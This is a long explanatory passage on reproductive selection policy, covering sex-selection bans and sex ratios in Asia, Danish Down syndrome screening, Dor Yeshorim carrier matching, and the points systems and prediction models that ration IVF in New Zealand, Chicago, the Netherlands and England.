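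China's sex ratios at birth were probably never as high as officials recorded. Birth figures for 1980 to 2000 give 112.9 boys per 100 girls, but the 2020 census found a ratio of 108.9 among people aged 20 to 40. Differences in death rates cannot explain a gap this large. Many parents hid their daughters from family planning officials, and the girls entered the records later, when they needed papers for school. Mei and Jiang calculate that about 7.3 million girls were truly missing from these birth years, compared with an earlier estimate of 8.5 million. *The Sex Ratio at Birth for 5,338,853 Deliveries in China* also gives lower census ratios, 116.9 for 2000 and 117.9 for 2010. The ratio did still rise, and *Sex selection and non‐invasive prenatal testing* attributes 40% to 50% of the rise to ultrasound access.

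### Bans, and South Korea's return to normal

South Korea banned revealing the sex of a fetus in 1987, according to Das Gupta (2021). Abortion was already illegal, though the authorities tolerated it. The sex ratio at birth was 108.8 boys per 100 girls that year and 113.2 the next, and it stayed above 111 until 1997. India outlawed prenatal sex tests in 1994, but Pew Research Center puts its average ratio at around 110 over two decades.

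China forbids both sex tests and abortions without a medical reason. 南风窗's *“女孩也很好”，但新生男孩越来越多* (2026), a Chinese magazine article whose title means "Girls are fine too, but more and more newborns are boys", gives a ratio of 111.7 boys per 100 girls at birth for 2024. In the 2020 census, the ratio was close to normal among second children, at 106.8, but 132.9 among third children. Parents who have a third child may be the most determined to have a son. The article also describes a ring that smuggled blood samples from more than 100,000 pregnant women out of the country before customs officers broke it up in December 2025. A laboratory can identify the sex of a fetus from its DNA in the mother's blood, so a ban on ultrasound disclosure is easier to evade than it was in 1987.

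The bans may have kept the ratios from rising further, but none of them brought the ratio back to normal quickly. South Korea's ratio did return to normal, and Chung and Das Gupta (2007), in *The Decline of Son Preference in South Korea*, explain the delay. Son preference was already weakening as the country industrialised, but ultrasound made it easier for parents who still wanted sons to act on that preference, and this effect was stronger until the mid-1990s. Chung and Das Gupta attribute the weakening mainly to a change in norms across the whole society, which affected even people whose own income and education had not changed. The government had promoted small families with posters of a happy father of two daughters, and in the 1990s it campaigned directly against sex selection.

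In surveys, the share of married women who wanted a son fell from 18.0% in 2000 to 5.7% in 2015, according to Cho. By 2015, people with one child were more likely to prefer a daughter than a son. In 2024 the Constitutional Court struck down what was left of the ban.

Parents may still be selecting for sex even when the sex ratio at birth is normal. Edlund and Lee (2013), in *Son Preference, Sex Selection and Economic Development*, found that over 60 years the link between Korean parents' status and their share of sons went from negative to positive. They argue that parents were still choosing sons and that only which parents did so had changed. *Old Habits Die Hard* points to another way parents can act on a preference for sons. They can stop having children once a son is born, which does not show up in the sex ratio at birth.

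India may now be following South Korea. NDTV's *India Sees Rise In Girl Births In Areas Where Preference For Sons Was Highest* (2026) reports that the rise in girl births is clearest among second and later births, where sex selection used to be most common.

### Down syndrome screening in Denmark

Down syndrome comes from an extra copy of chromosome 21, and its likelihood rises with the mother's age. Many European health services therefore used to offer diagnostic testing based on age alone. *Survey of prenatal screening policies in Europe for structural malformations* lists the rules in force in 2004, when the usual cut-off was 35. Denmark dropped its age rule that year and began offering every pregnant woman a free risk assessment, the combined first-trimester test.

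The test takes place between about the eleventh and fourteenth weeks. A sonographer measures the nuchal translucency, a layer of fluid behind the fetus's neck, which tends to be thicker in Down syndrome. A blood sample gives the levels of two substances from the placenta, PAPP-A (usually lower than normal in an affected pregnancy) and free beta-hCG (usually higher). *Trends in Non-invasive Prenatal Screening and Invasive Testing in Denmark* lists the other inputs, including the mother's age, weight, smoking and diabetes, and whether she conceived naturally.

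The software starts from the risk for the woman's age and multiplies it by a factor for each measurement. The factor is the likelihood ratio: how much more often that measurement occurs in affected pregnancies than in unaffected ones. For small risks, the calculation is roughly

risk = risk for age × scan factor × blood factor

Suppose a woman of 30 starts with a risk of 1 in 600. If her scan result is three times as common in affected pregnancies as in unaffected ones, and her blood result twice as common, her risk becomes 6 in 600, or 1 in 100. A woman of 40 might start at 1 in 70. A reassuring scan (a factor of 0.2) and reassuring blood levels (0.5) would lower her risk to 1 in 700. The old age rule would have offered diagnostic testing only to the older woman, but the combined test would offer it only to the younger one.

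The Danish threshold is a 1 in 300 chance of Down syndrome. Women above it can have a diagnostic test, in which a doctor samples the placenta or the fluid around the fetus. This carries a small risk of miscarriage. *Increased nuchal translucency thickness and normal chromosomal microarray* reports that clinics also offer diagnosis to women below the threshold if the fluid layer is at least 3.5 millimetres thick. Some high-risk women can choose a further blood test for fetal DNA instead of the diagnostic test. Of every 300 women with a chance of exactly 1 in 300, 299 are carrying a fetus without Down syndrome. A threshold of 1 in 1,000 would miss fewer cases but send many more women for a procedure that might end a healthy pregnancy. The women being screened did not choose how the threshold balances these two harms.

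More than 90% of pregnant women in Denmark take the combined test, and about 95% of those who receive a diagnosis of Down syndrome have an abortion. Danish women had 55 to 65 babies with the condition each year from 2000 to 2004, but 31 in 2005 and 32 in 2006. Over the same years, the number of invasive tests fell by about half, because the combined test identified women at risk more accurately than age did. By 2019, there were fewer than twenty births with the condition a year. Screening had a similar effect in Taiwan, where *The Impact of Down Syndrome Screening on Taiwanese Down Syndrome Births* reports that Down syndrome births fell from 22.3 to 7.8 per 100,000 live births between 2001 and 2010.

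A rough calculation shows why a voluntary offer can have such a large effect. If 90% of women take a test that flags 90% of affected pregnancies, all the women carrying those flagged pregnancies have the diagnosis confirmed, and 95% of them then have an abortion, affected births fall by 77% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95). The fall in 2005 was smaller because the age rule had already led to some diagnoses.

### The disability critique and the reply from autonomy

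Adrienne Asch, a bioethicist, supported abortion rights but condemned abortion on grounds of disability. She argued that the problems parents fear come more from a lack of social support and acceptance than from the disability itself. On this view, screening deals with a social failure by preventing the births of the people it affects. Other critics say that parents decide on the basis of stereotypes or outdated information, and that people with Down syndrome will reasonably see the practice as a judgement on their own lives. That judgement could also become partly self-fulfilling, because fewer births leave fewer families to campaign for schools and services, and the next couple who receive a diagnosis may then expect less help.

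Defenders of reproductive autonomy reply that a woman who ends a pregnancy is deciding what she can take on, not necessarily judging anyone else's worth. The burden of raising the child would fall mainly on her. The political theorist Claire McKinney cites a 1999 study in which 56% of mothers of a child with Down syndrome had jobs, against 76% of other mothers. Better support would narrow that gap, but a pregnant woman has to decide under current conditions. A law against abortion for this reason would also require someone to investigate her motives.

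The autonomy reply is a strong argument against a ban but a weaker defence of how a health service offers the test, because it assumes that women are free to refuse. Many Down syndrome advocates focus on this point, and ask for accurate information about life with the condition instead of limits on abortion. Denmark's uptake rate of above 90% cannot settle whether they are right to worry. Uptake could be that high because nearly everybody wants the test, or because refusing a routine appointment feels irresponsible.

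### Dor Yeshorim

Tay–Sachs disease is a recessive condition that destroys the nervous system and kills in early childhood. Rozenberg and Pereira (2001) report in *The frequency of Tay-Sachs disease causing mutations in the Brazilian Jewish population* that 1 in 29 Ashkenazi Jews is a carrier and about 1 in 3,500 Ashkenazi newborns has the disease. These figures are consistent. If couples form at random, both partners are carriers in 1 in 841 couples, and a quarter of those couples' children have the disease, or 1 in 3,364 of all newborns.

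Most ultra-Orthodox Jews reject abortion, so prenatal diagnosis was of little use to them. But their families usually arrange marriages, which allowed the community to act earlier. Josef Ekstein, a rabbi in New York who had lost four children to Tay–Sachs, founded Dor Yeshorim in the early 1980s to test young people before they became engaged.

Students give a blood sample, typically at school, and receive an identification number instead of a result. When two families are considering a match, they phone a hotline with both numbers. Staff check the records and say only whether the couple is compatible. A couple is incompatible if both people carry a harmful variant in the same gene, and the families then normally drop the match. A couple with only one carrier gets the same answer as a couple with none. *Genetics and genomic medicine in Israel* calls this anonymity a very important condition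 for the community and one of the main reasons for the programme's success.

Cases of Tay–Sachs among Ashkenazi Jews have fallen by about 90% since the 1970s. Before then, 50 to 70 Jewish babies a year were born with it in the United States. In 2003, North America had ten affected babies, none of them in a Jewish family, and Israel had one.

Dor Yeshorim accounts for only part of the fall in Tay–Sachs. *Do people from the Jewish community prefer ancestry-based or pan-ethnic expanded carrier screening?* links the fall to screening that began in the 1970s, before the programme existed. In less Orthodox communities, people learned their own carrier status, and couples at risk could have a pregnancy tested. Parents ended 583 of the 604 pregnancies in which Tay–Sachs was diagnosed between 1969 and 1998. *Recommendation of premarital genetic screening in the Syrian Jewish community* says that premarital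 programmes "contributed" to the decline.

The programme prevents the disease without trying to remove the gene variants that cause it. When 1 person in 29 is a carrier, the frequency of the variants is about 1.7%. If every affected child dies young, the formula *q* / (1 + *q*) from the previous section implies that the variants would take about 57 generations to become half as common. Keeping carriers from having children together stops even this slow decline, because no affected children are born. Carriers can have as many children as anybody else, whereas Laughlin's model law could have sterilised them.

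### Secrecy and social pressure

A carrier who is never told lacks information that may matter to other people. *The Israeli national population program* gives the usual argument for disclosure, which is that relatives can learn the variant is in the family and get tested.

The same article gives the opposing argument that reproductive screening exists to find couples at risk, so an individual's carrier status is incidental. Secrecy has a further drawback for people who later leave the community or marry someone outside the programme, because they may not know they have a reason to be tested again. It also leaves the organisation to decide which diseases are serious enough to prevent a marriage.

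Defenders of secrecy argue that carriers are healthy and that open results would harm them. In a community where families investigate a prospective partner's relatives, known carriers, and perhaps their siblings, could struggle to find a spouse. For Tay–Sachs alone, a carrier is incompatible with only 1 in 29 potential partners, so the stigma would be far out of proportion to the medical problem.

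The concern about social pressure is harder to answer. The test is legally voluntary, but it has become a normal step before an engagement, and a young person who refuses it may have trouble finding a match. A couple told they are incompatible could still marry, though probably against the wishes of both families. Testing people before they become attached makes the result easier to accept, but it also means that many of those tested are teenagers following a rule their elders chose.

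### Preference, default and rule

The preference for sons persists among families who move to countries where almost nobody shares it. Meh, Jha and Franco (2022), in *Trends in female-selective abortion among Asian diasporas*, report that selective abortion also occurs among people of Indian and Chinese origin abroad. Cho reviews an estimate that, in the United States, Chinese parents aborted roughly 900 girls who would have been third or fourth children from 1991 to 2004, and Indian parents nearly 1,270 from 1992 to 2004. The US health system did not encourage these abortions, so the aim came from the families, and ultrasound made it possible to act on it.

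In Denmark, the way the health service offered the test probably mattered more. Fewer than a third of pregnant women in the Netherlands took the same combined test in the early 2010s. Most Dutch women under 36 had to pay for it, and midwives first asked whether they wanted to hear about screening at all. Attitudes to disability and abortion may differ between the two countries, but probably not enough to explain the whole gap. Danish health officials determined which women would face a decision and at what level of risk, though the women made the final decision themselves.

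Dor Yeshorim's rule came from within the community, and it mainly determined how families avoided the disease. Less Orthodox Jews achieved a similar outcome with disclosed test results and prenatal diagnosis. No state enforces the rule, so its authority depends on families continuing to follow it.

Stopping all three practices would reverse some of their effects more fully than others. If Danish women stopped taking the test, Down syndrome births would return to their natural level within about a year, because the extra chromosome usually isn't inherited. Tay–Sachs would also return to close to its old rate if carriers again chose spouses without regard to carrier status. The sex ratio at birth can return to normal just as quickly, but the imbalance among people already born lasts for their lifetimes. In 2020, China had 17.5 million more men than women aged 20 to 40. Part of that surplus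 is natural, but many men in that age group will be unable to find a wife.

### Choosing an embryo's sex in American clinics

IVF lets parents choose a child's sex without an abortion. PGT-A, the test that counts an embryo's chromosomes, also shows whether the embryo is XX or XY, so a clinic that orders it for medical reasons learns the sex at no extra cost. ASRM's *Use of reproductive technology for sex selection for nonmedical reasons* (2022) notes that the share of American IVF cycles with genetic testing rose from under 4% in 2008 to over 40% in 2018. Many patients therefore face a choice they never asked for. Others are fertile and go through IVF solely to choose their child's sex.

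Few people object to choosing a child's sex when the family carries a disease that affects mainly boys, such as haemophilia. Choosing it without a medical reason is illegal in Canada and several European countries, but no American state prohibited it when ASRM published its opinion, and most American clinics offered it. In 1999, ASRM's ethics committee discouraged starting IVF for this purpose. Two years later it accepted selection before conception, for example by sorting sperm, for parents who wanted a child of the other sex from those they had, known as family balancing. It now says that clinics should not encourage non-medical selection but have no ethical duty to provide or refuse it. It advises clinics to put their policy in writing and to discuss the embryos' sex with patients before testing. In 2007, the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists opposed selection even for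 family balancing.

ASRM bases the case for allowing sex selection for nonmedical reasons on patients' autonomy. Parents may want to raise both a son and a daughter without thinking either sex superior, and clinics are poorly placed to police their motives. Opponents object first that the woman takes on the risks of IVF for no medical benefit, perhaps under pressure from her partner or relatives. Critics also argue that parents who pay for a girl or a boy may expect the child to behave like one, and that accepting this choice makes it harder to refuse selection for other traits. The committee does not resolve the disagreement, so it leaves each clinic to set its own rule.

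The effect on the American population depends on whether patients want the same thing. In Gallup polls between 1997 and 2018, people asked to suppose they could have only one child preferred a boy by an average of 11 percentage points. But in a 2004 survey about larger families, half wanted equal numbers of boys and girls, and those who wanted more of one sex were almost evenly split. Only 8% were interested in using sex selection. The respondents were members of the general public, and fertility patients may choose differently.

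IVF accounts for about 2.8% of American births. If all of those families chose boys, the national sex ratio at birth would rise from 105 boys per 100 girls to about 111, close to China's today. If only a third chose the sex, and 60% of those chose boys, it would rise to 105.3. Within a community whose members shared a preference, the ratio could change much more with little effect on the national figure.

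## Points systems for funded IVF in New Zealand and Chicago

Choosing between embryos requires an IVF cycle, which somebody has to pay for. A private cycle in New Zealand cost 11,000 to 13,000 New Zealand dollars in 2017, according to Te Ara, the country's official encyclopedia, which means many couples can have IVF only if the state pays. Since 2000, state funding has depended on a score out of 100. A charity in Chicago uses a different score out of 100 to award IVF grants. Both systems give credit for youth and for having no children, but New Zealand's favours couples who are unlikely to conceive without help, while Chicago's favours women who are likely to conceive with it.

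### New Zealand's five criteria

The fertility score is one of New Zealand's Clinical Priority Access Criteria (CPAC), a set of points systems for planned care. Cumming and Tenbensel (2024), in *Explicit priority-setting in Aotearoa New Zealand*, explain that the criteria were meant to make waiting lists more consistent. Work on the fertility score began in 1997, and 48 health professionals and consumers helped develop it, according to *Development of clinical priority access criteria for assisted reproduction and its evaluation* (2012).

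Three of the five criteria are social: how long the couple have been infertile, how many children they have, and whether either partner has been sterilised. The other two are the diagnosis and the woman's age. On the form that clinics used around 2010, a couple could get up to 50 points for duration, 30 for having no children at home, and 20 if neither partner had been sterilised. These add up to 100, so diagnosis and age can only lower the total. Unexplained infertility lowers it a lot, because many couples with this diagnosis eventually conceive on their own. In the Auckland region, they have to wait until they have been infertile for five years, according to Northern Region Fertility Service's *Detail on Eligibility for Publicly Funded Fertility Services* (2018).

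A couple needs 65 points for funding, although the designers had argued for 55. Clinicians and patients shaped the weights, but the Ministry of Health, which held the budget, set the threshold and so determined how many couples would qualify.

Suppose a 33-year-old woman has blocked fallopian tubes and no children. She and her partner first saw a doctor about it two years ago. They get 20 points for duration, 30 for having no children and 20 because neither has been sterilised. If her age and diagnosis take nothing off, they score 70 and qualify. If her partner had a vasectomy during an earlier marriage, the sterilisation points fall from 20 to 10 and the total to 60, so the couple do not qualify. A year later, their duration points rise from 20 to 40, which brings their total to 80.

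A wait makes sense for couples with unexplained infertility because some will no longer need IVF by the end of it. This couple will still need IVF, and the woman will be a year older. The designers counted sterilisation for fairness between couples, not because of medical need.

### What happened to 1,386 couples

The 2012 evaluation followed 1,386 couples referred to one specialist service between 1998 and 2005. Of these, 643 (46%) were eligible for funding within a year of referral and 451 (33%) became eligible later, mostly within five years. The other 292 (21%) would never be eligible. In all, 762 women gave birth, 473 after treatment and 289 without it.

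Compared with couples who were never eligible, those eligible at once had births without treatment at about half the rate (hazard ratio 0.51), and those who had to wait had them at nearly twice the rate (1.86). The waiting group also had the most pregnancies overall, mainly without treatment. The score was therefore a fairly good way to give IVF first to couples who needed it, and the wait spared many others a treatment they turned out not to need.

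The system's permanent exclusions were less clearly justified. Never-eligible women aged 40 or over gave birth after treatment at 0.37 times the rate of the first group, which supports an age limit if the aim is births. Never-eligible women under 40 did about as well with treatment as those who were eligible at once. Most were presumably excluded because they had children or a sterilised partner, rather than because IVF would have failed.

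The score also ranks couples poorly within a single diagnosis. Farquhar, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2011), in *Accessing fertility treatment in New Zealand*, studied couples with unexplained infertility and found an area under the curve of 0.63, meaning that the score would put a random pair of couples in the right order 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A Dutch prediction model ranked couples no better, but its threshold would have allowed treatment for 41% of them, compared with 15% under New Zealand's.

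### Weight and smoking

A couple with a perfect score can still be excluded from funding by a separate set of rules. The most disputed rule requires the woman's body mass index (BMI), which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres, to be 32 or lower. For a woman 1.65 metres tall, the limit is about 87 kilograms. The clinic group Fertility Associates still listed this limit in its guide *Public funding and eligibility* in July 2026.

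All regions require the woman to be under 40 at referral, but other exclusions depend on where the couple live. In Auckland and Northland, neither partner may smoke or vape, and the man's BMI may not exceed 40. Elsewhere, the smoking rule covers only the woman, and the man has no BMI limit. Under the Auckland region's 2018 rules, a smoker could meet the smoking requirement by quitting for three months. Auckland also refuses couples who have two children together, whatever the children's ages, while other regions count only children under 12 who live at home at least half the time.

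New regulations in September 2026 covered who can use public health care at all. They largely kept the 2011 rules, according to the New Zealand Ministry of Health's *Healthy Futures (Pae Ora) (Eligibility) Regulations 2026* (2026).

The BMI limit applies whatever the cause of the infertility. *New Zealand's BMI threshold for publicly funded fertility treatment is outdated* (Truyts, Martin-Anatias and Davies, 2024) describes Nina, a 37-year-old dance teacher who was refused funding because of her weight, although the problem was her husband's sperm count. Another woman, Paratta, was refused because of her weight, hurried to lose enough to qualify, and was then refused again because she had turned 40.

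### Māori and Pacific women

A single BMI limit excludes more people in some groups than in others. *Implementation framework for chronic disease intervention effectiveness* reports that 47% of Māori have a BMI above 30, compared with 29% of European and other New Zealanders. Obesity is 80% more common in Māori women than in European women, and more than twice as common in Pacific women as in European women, according to *Ethnic differences in risk factors for obesity in New Zealand infants*. Truyts and colleagues add that Polynesians are much leaner than Europeans at the same BMI, so the limit may overstate the risk for the women it excludes most often.

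*Māori and Pacific Experiences of Infertility* (Le Grice, Latimer and colleagues, 2023) also identifies the limit as a barrier to both referral and funding. There are other barriers. The study found that medical language and unfamiliar procedures could discourage people, and RNZ's *Highly fertile* reports that clinics have very few Māori or Pacific egg and sperm donors. Some people may not know that the services exist.

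Nobody knows how many Māori and Pacific women would have had a child under a different rule. Cumming and Tenbensel found no data on how any of the CPAC scores had affected different population groups in 25 years of use. Te Ara's entry says that the BMI limit "varies" for Māori and Pacific women, but the clinics publish one limit for everyone. Women above the limit can still pay for private IVF, which has no BMI restriction according to 1News' *Calls to change BMI requirements for publicly-funded IVF treatment* (2023), so the rule most affects those who cannot afford it.

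### The medical case for the limit, and the replies

Obesity makes IVF less likely to work. Tremellen, Wilkinson and Savulescu, in *Should obese women's access to assisted fertility treatment be limited?*, put the reduction in live births at up to 30% for severely obese women. Obesity also makes pregnancy more dangerous, raising the mother's risk of diabetes, high blood pressure and a caesarean birth. A service that can't treat everybody could get more births, and safer ones, by treating other women first. Unlike age, weight can go down, so a refusal may only delay treatment.

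Tremellen and colleagues accept the risks but oppose a ban. They were responding to a professional guideline that set the BMI limit at 35, which is more lenient than New Zealand's funding rule. A Flinders University summary of their argument notes that up to a third of women above that limit are metabolically healthy, and that there is little evidence that pregnancy is especially risky for them. *It is not justified to reject fertility treatment based on obesity* (2017) argues that refusing these women is inconsistent, because doctors treat other women who have a high risk of complications. It supports encouraging women to lose weight, but not withholding treatment from those who try and fail.

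At the Odense clinic described earlier, the pregnancy rate per egg collection was about 42% lower at ages 35 to 39 than at 34 or under, a larger drop than the one for severe obesity. Yet New Zealand accepts referrals up to a woman's fortieth birthday. If the aim is to maximise births per cycle, an absolute bar at a BMI of 32 is hard to justify.

The argument for delaying treatment depends on weight loss improving the outcome. Truyts and colleagues cite FIT-PLESE, a randomised trial in which one group of infertile women followed a weight-loss programme and another exercised without losing weight. Live-birth rates did not differ significantly between the groups. The result doesn't rule out a benefit from larger or slower weight loss, but it is a poor basis for telling a 38-year-old woman to delay treatment for a year while she diets.

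Brown (2019), in *Irresponsibly Infertile?*, concludes that the evidence does not support the arguments from effectiveness and cost. She leaves open the argument that people whose infertility results from avoidable behaviour deserve treatment less, but doubts that a health service could apply it in practice. Even if one could, the argument would not justify refusing Nina, because her weight did not cause the infertility.

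Some members of the public accept such limits. In an Australian exercise reported in *Disinvestment policy and the public funding of assisted reproductive technologies*, community members recommended withholding subsidies from smokers and obese women, but allowing them to appeal. An appeal would let a doctor consider the cause of infertility and the woman's general health, which a fixed limit leaves out.

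### The Chicago grant score

The Chicago Coalition for Family Building gives donated IVF cycles and cash grants to people who cannot afford treatment. Applicants must have an income below $200,000 and no more than one living child. *Validation of prognosis-based in vitro fertilization grant selection criteria* (Bakkensen, Heisler and colleagues, 2023) describes how the charity scores applicants.

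| Item | Maximum points | How an applicant earns them |
|---|---|---|
| Woman's age | 15 | 15 points at 30 or under, 10 at 31–34, 5 at 35–37, 3 at 38–39 |
| AMH, a hormone that indicates how many eggs remain | 15 | more points for a higher level |
| FSH, a hormone that rises as the egg supply falls | 5 | more points for a lower level |
| BMI | 5 | 5 points in the normal range, 3 at 30–34 |
| Uterus | 5 | doctor's judgement |
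| Sperm | 5 | doctor's judgement |
| No living children | 5 | all or nothing |
| Personal statement | 45 | doctor's judgement |

The first seven items make up the 55 "medical" points, although one of them, having no children, is not a medical fact. Two fertility specialists score each application separately, and the charity averages their totals. The highest scorers each year get the grants. There is no pass mark, so an applicant's chances depend on who else applies.

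A woman of 30 with an AMH of 2.5 and an FSH of 7 earns all 35 points for age and hormones, while a woman of 38 with an AMH of 1.2 and the same FSH earns 13. If they are otherwise equal, the older woman can score higher only if her personal statement earns at least 23 points more than the younger woman's. The statement is worth up to 45 points, so the score measures writing and sympathy as well as prognosis. An applicant in Chicago loses two points for a BMI of 33, which rules out public funding in New Zealand.

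The charity also has absolute exclusions, including a BMI above 40. Women using their own eggs cannot apply if they are 42 or older, have a very low AMH or a high FSH, or have had three failed fresh IVF cycles. A woman using donor eggs gets the full 35 points, since her own egg supply no longer matters.

### What the Chicago birth rates can show

From 2015 to 2019, the charity reviewed 435 applications and awarded 59 grants, or about one in seven. Forty-three recipients (73%) had a baby from a single cycle, counting all the embryos transferred. Among the 51 who used their own eggs, 68.6% had a baby, compared with a national average of 37.1%. Most of them were young, but the gap remained among women under 35, with 74.4% having a baby compared with 47.8% nationally.

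Chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Only 39 recipients were under 35, so the uncertainty around 74.4% runs from roughly 59% to 85%, but even the lower end is above the national figure. However, the national average includes women with very few eggs and women who have already had several failed cycles, many of whom the charity would not have allowed to apply. These exclusions, which came before any scoring, could have produced much of the gap. Age differences within the under-35 group and the quality of the clinics may also have contributed.

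Bakkensen and colleagues acknowledge that the study was not randomised and that national averages may not represent unselected grant applicants. A fairer test would compare high and low scorers among people who met the entry rules. The charity could award some grants by lottery to eligible applicants and check whether those with higher scores had more babies. It would also need to test the 55 medical points separately, since the personal statement could have added either noise or useful information missing from the laboratory results.

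Even a score that predicted births perfectly would not show how many births the grants added, because some women with a good prognosis would have conceived naturally, found another grant or borrowed the money.

### Need, benefit or a lottery

The New Zealand Ministry of Health (2025) bases priority for public services on need and the ability to benefit. In the fertility score, diagnosis and duration of infertility are proxies for need, and the woman's age is a proxy for the ability to benefit. The points for children and sterilisation are based on a different principle, that someone without a child has a stronger claim than someone who already has one or who chose to be sterilised.

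Chicago's medical points are meant to increase births per dollar. Suppose a charity can pay for 100 cycles at $15,000 each. Half its applicants have a 70% chance of a baby and half have a 30% chance. A lottery would produce about 50 babies at $30,000 each, while funding only those with a 70% chance would produce about 70 at $21,400 each. Selecting by prognosis would give 20 more families a child for the same money, but applicants with a 30% chance, who may have no other way to pay, would get nothing.

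Bakkensen and colleagues compare their score to the one that American hospitals adopted in 2002 for liver transplants. The liver score predicts whether a patient will survive the next three months, and the patients most likely to die get priority. Because it ranks people by need, it is closer to New Zealand's system than to Chicago's.

Most American fertility charities use a lottery or a personal statement. A lottery gives every eligible applicant the same chance, and no one has to judge who would make a more deserving parent. But it also spends money on cycles that doctors expect to fail. A compromise would be to require a minimum prognosis and draw lots among those who meet it. The philosophical paper *Who gets the gametes?* instead defends a points system that would rank patients by age, harmful substance use and whether they already have children. It justifies these criteria on the grounds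 that they bear on the child's welfare, the patient's welfare and the effectiveness of treatment.

New Zealand's points system favours childless couples with a long history of infertility or a clear diagnosis, and disadvantages people starting second families. Under Auckland's 2018 rules, a single woman or lesbian without a known biological cause of infertility could qualify only after 12 failed cycles of donor insemination. Chicago's system favours women around 30 with plenty of eggs, and applicants who write moving statements. A 39-year-old woman with blocked tubes could score high in New Zealand and low in Chicago. A lottery favours no applicant, though people still have to hear about it and apply.

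Patients who pay for their own treatment can also face limits based on prognosis. Ducharme (2026) reports in *Many IVF Clinics Set Age Limits. Doctors and Policymakers Are Pushing Back* that American clinics often don't let patients over 45 use their own eggs, and may refuse younger people if doctors doubt that treatment will work.

### Why the effect on genes is small

Funders use these rules to select prospective parents, not embryos. A vasectomy, a work visa or two more years of trying to conceive is almost no guide to the genes a child would inherit. BMI is the most likely exception because it is partly heritable, and Truyts and colleagues argue that weight limits echo eugenic ideas about who is fit to reproduce. The stated purpose of New Zealand's limit is a successful pregnancy and a healthy baby, not a reduction in the population's weight.

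Any genetic effect would be tiny. Te Ara reports 1,343 births from assisted reproduction in 2014, or 2.25% of all births in New Zealand. If the BMI limit prevented 300 births a year, about 0.5% of the total, and those children would for genetic reasons have grown up with an average BMI 1.5 units above everyone else's, then by the "share times shift" formula the limit would lower the generation's average BMI by 0.0075 units. That is about 20 grams for an adult 1.65 metres tall. The 300 births and the 1.5 units are invented figures, and both are probably too high. The limit would also leave up to 300 couples a year without a baby they could otherwise have had, and on the obesity figures above, a disproportionate number of them would be Māori or Pacific.

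## Prediction models behind IVF access in the Netherlands and England

Points systems like New Zealand's rank applicants by a score, whereas Dutch clinics estimate a couple's chance of conceiving without help within a year. England's national guideline relies on similar formulas, but economists use them to work out which age groups the health service should treat, and patients never see the results.

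### The Hunault model

The Dutch formula takes its name from Hunault, who published it with colleagues in 2004, using the records of 2,459 couples from three earlier studies. It is meant mainly for couples whose tests have found no clear cause of infertility. The five inputs are the woman's age, how long the couple have been trying, whether there has been an earlier pregnancy, the percentage of sperm that swim, and whether a GP or a specialist referred them. NICE's *Fertility prediction models and IVF access* (2026) sets out the calculation:

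chance of a natural conception leading to a birth = 1 − 0.181^exp(PI)

PI, the prognostic index, is a weighted sum. It starts at zero and loses 0.03 for each year of the woman's age up to 31, 0.08 for each year after that, 0.19 for each year of trying, 0.58 if there has been no earlier pregnancy and 0.25 if a specialist made the referral. It gains 0.008 for each percentage point of swimming sperm. (NICE's appendix prints a minus sign before the sperm weight, but only a plus sign reproduces its results.)

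If the chance is below 30%, Dutch clinics suggest treatment, usually starting with intrauterine insemination (IUI), in which a doctor places sperm in the womb. If it is 30% or more, they advise the couple to keep trying for another six months first. The table applies the formula to a couple who have been trying for 18 months, where 40% of the man's sperm are swimming.

| Woman's age | Earlier pregnancy | Referred by | Predicted chance | Dutch advice |
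|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | no | GP | 33% | wait six months |
| 30 | yes | GP | 51% | wait six months |
| 30 | no | specialist | 27% | treat |
| 34 | no | GP | 26% | treat |

The referral matters because couples who reach a specialist centre have, on average, more persistent fertility problems. Referral is a proxy for those problems, so two couples with identical test results can get different advice depending on their referral.

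### The evidence for waiting

The main Dutch trial tested the policy on couples just above the threshold. *Intrauterine insemination with controlled ovarian hyperstimulation versus expectant management* (Steures et al., 2006) randomised 253 couples with a predicted chance of 30% to 40%. Half had six months of IUI with drugs to stimulate the ovaries, and half had no treatment. By the end, 23% of the treated group and 27% of the waiting group had an ongoing pregnancy. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the trial made a large benefit from immediate treatment unlikely. ZonMw, a Dutch public research funder, paid for the trial.

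Couples below the threshold do seem to gain from treatment. In *Intrauterine insemination with ovarian stimulation versus expectant management for unexplained infertility*, Farquhar and colleagues (2018) randomised 201 New Zealand couples with a poor prognosis on the Hunault model. After up to three cycles of IUI with stimulation, 31% had a live birth, compared with 9% of those who waited. The two trials fit the Dutch policy well, but they do not show that 30% is the best threshold. They used different drugs and ran for different lengths of time, and neither compared 30% with, say, 25% or 40%.

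These trials also do not show how soon a couple should have IVF, since both tested IUI. *IVF works more quickly than IUI for patients with unexplained infertility* (Willows, 2026) reports on a newer study in which couples conceived faster on average with IVF. Speed matters to couples, but conceiving sooner is a different goal from increasing the share who eventually have a child.

Waiting lowers the chance of a birth from IVF more for older women than for younger ones. OPIS, a British prediction formula, gives a woman of 30 with unexplained infertility about a 42% chance in her first cycle, and a six-month delay lowers it by half a percentage point. For a woman of 37 who has been pregnant before, the same delay lowers the chance from 31% to 29%. If she had never been pregnant, the Hunault model would put her chance of conceiving naturally below 30%, and she would not have to wait. The Dutch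 rule therefore spares many of the patients most harmed by delay from having to wait.

These percentages also don't measure the burden on couples, who have already tried for a year or more and can feel refused when they are told to go home. If the formula is right, about 18 of every 100 couples with a 33% chance will conceive during the six months, and the other 82 will have waited without a pregnancy. Many couples and doctors do not follow the advice. Kersten and colleagues (2015), in *Overtreatment in couples with unexplained infertility*, found that more than a third of Dutch couples who should have waited had started treatment early.

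### NICE's verdict on the models

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), a public body, writes treatment guidelines for the National Health Service (NHS) in England. It published its new fertility guideline, NG257, on 31 March 2026. The guideline committee first reviewed 20 studies to see whether any formula could predict live births well enough to use with patients.

NICE judged each model on discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well a model ranks people, measured by the C-statistic, which is another name for the area under the curve in the New Zealand study. NICE wanted a C-statistic above 0.75, where guessing scores 0.5. Calibration is how closely the predicted number of births matches the actual number. NICE wanted between 80 and 120 actual births for every 100 predicted.

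No model met both criteria. When researchers tested the Hunault model on new couples, its pooled C-statistic was 0.71, and there were 74 births for every 100 it predicted. At that rate, a couple told they had a 33% chance would really have about a 25% chance, which is below the Dutch threshold. But the ratio of actual to predicted births came from only two studies, and its uncertainty range was so wide that it excluded almost nothing. OPIS had a C-statistic of 0.63. It predicted the number of births almost exactly in one of its three external tests and predicted too many in the other two.

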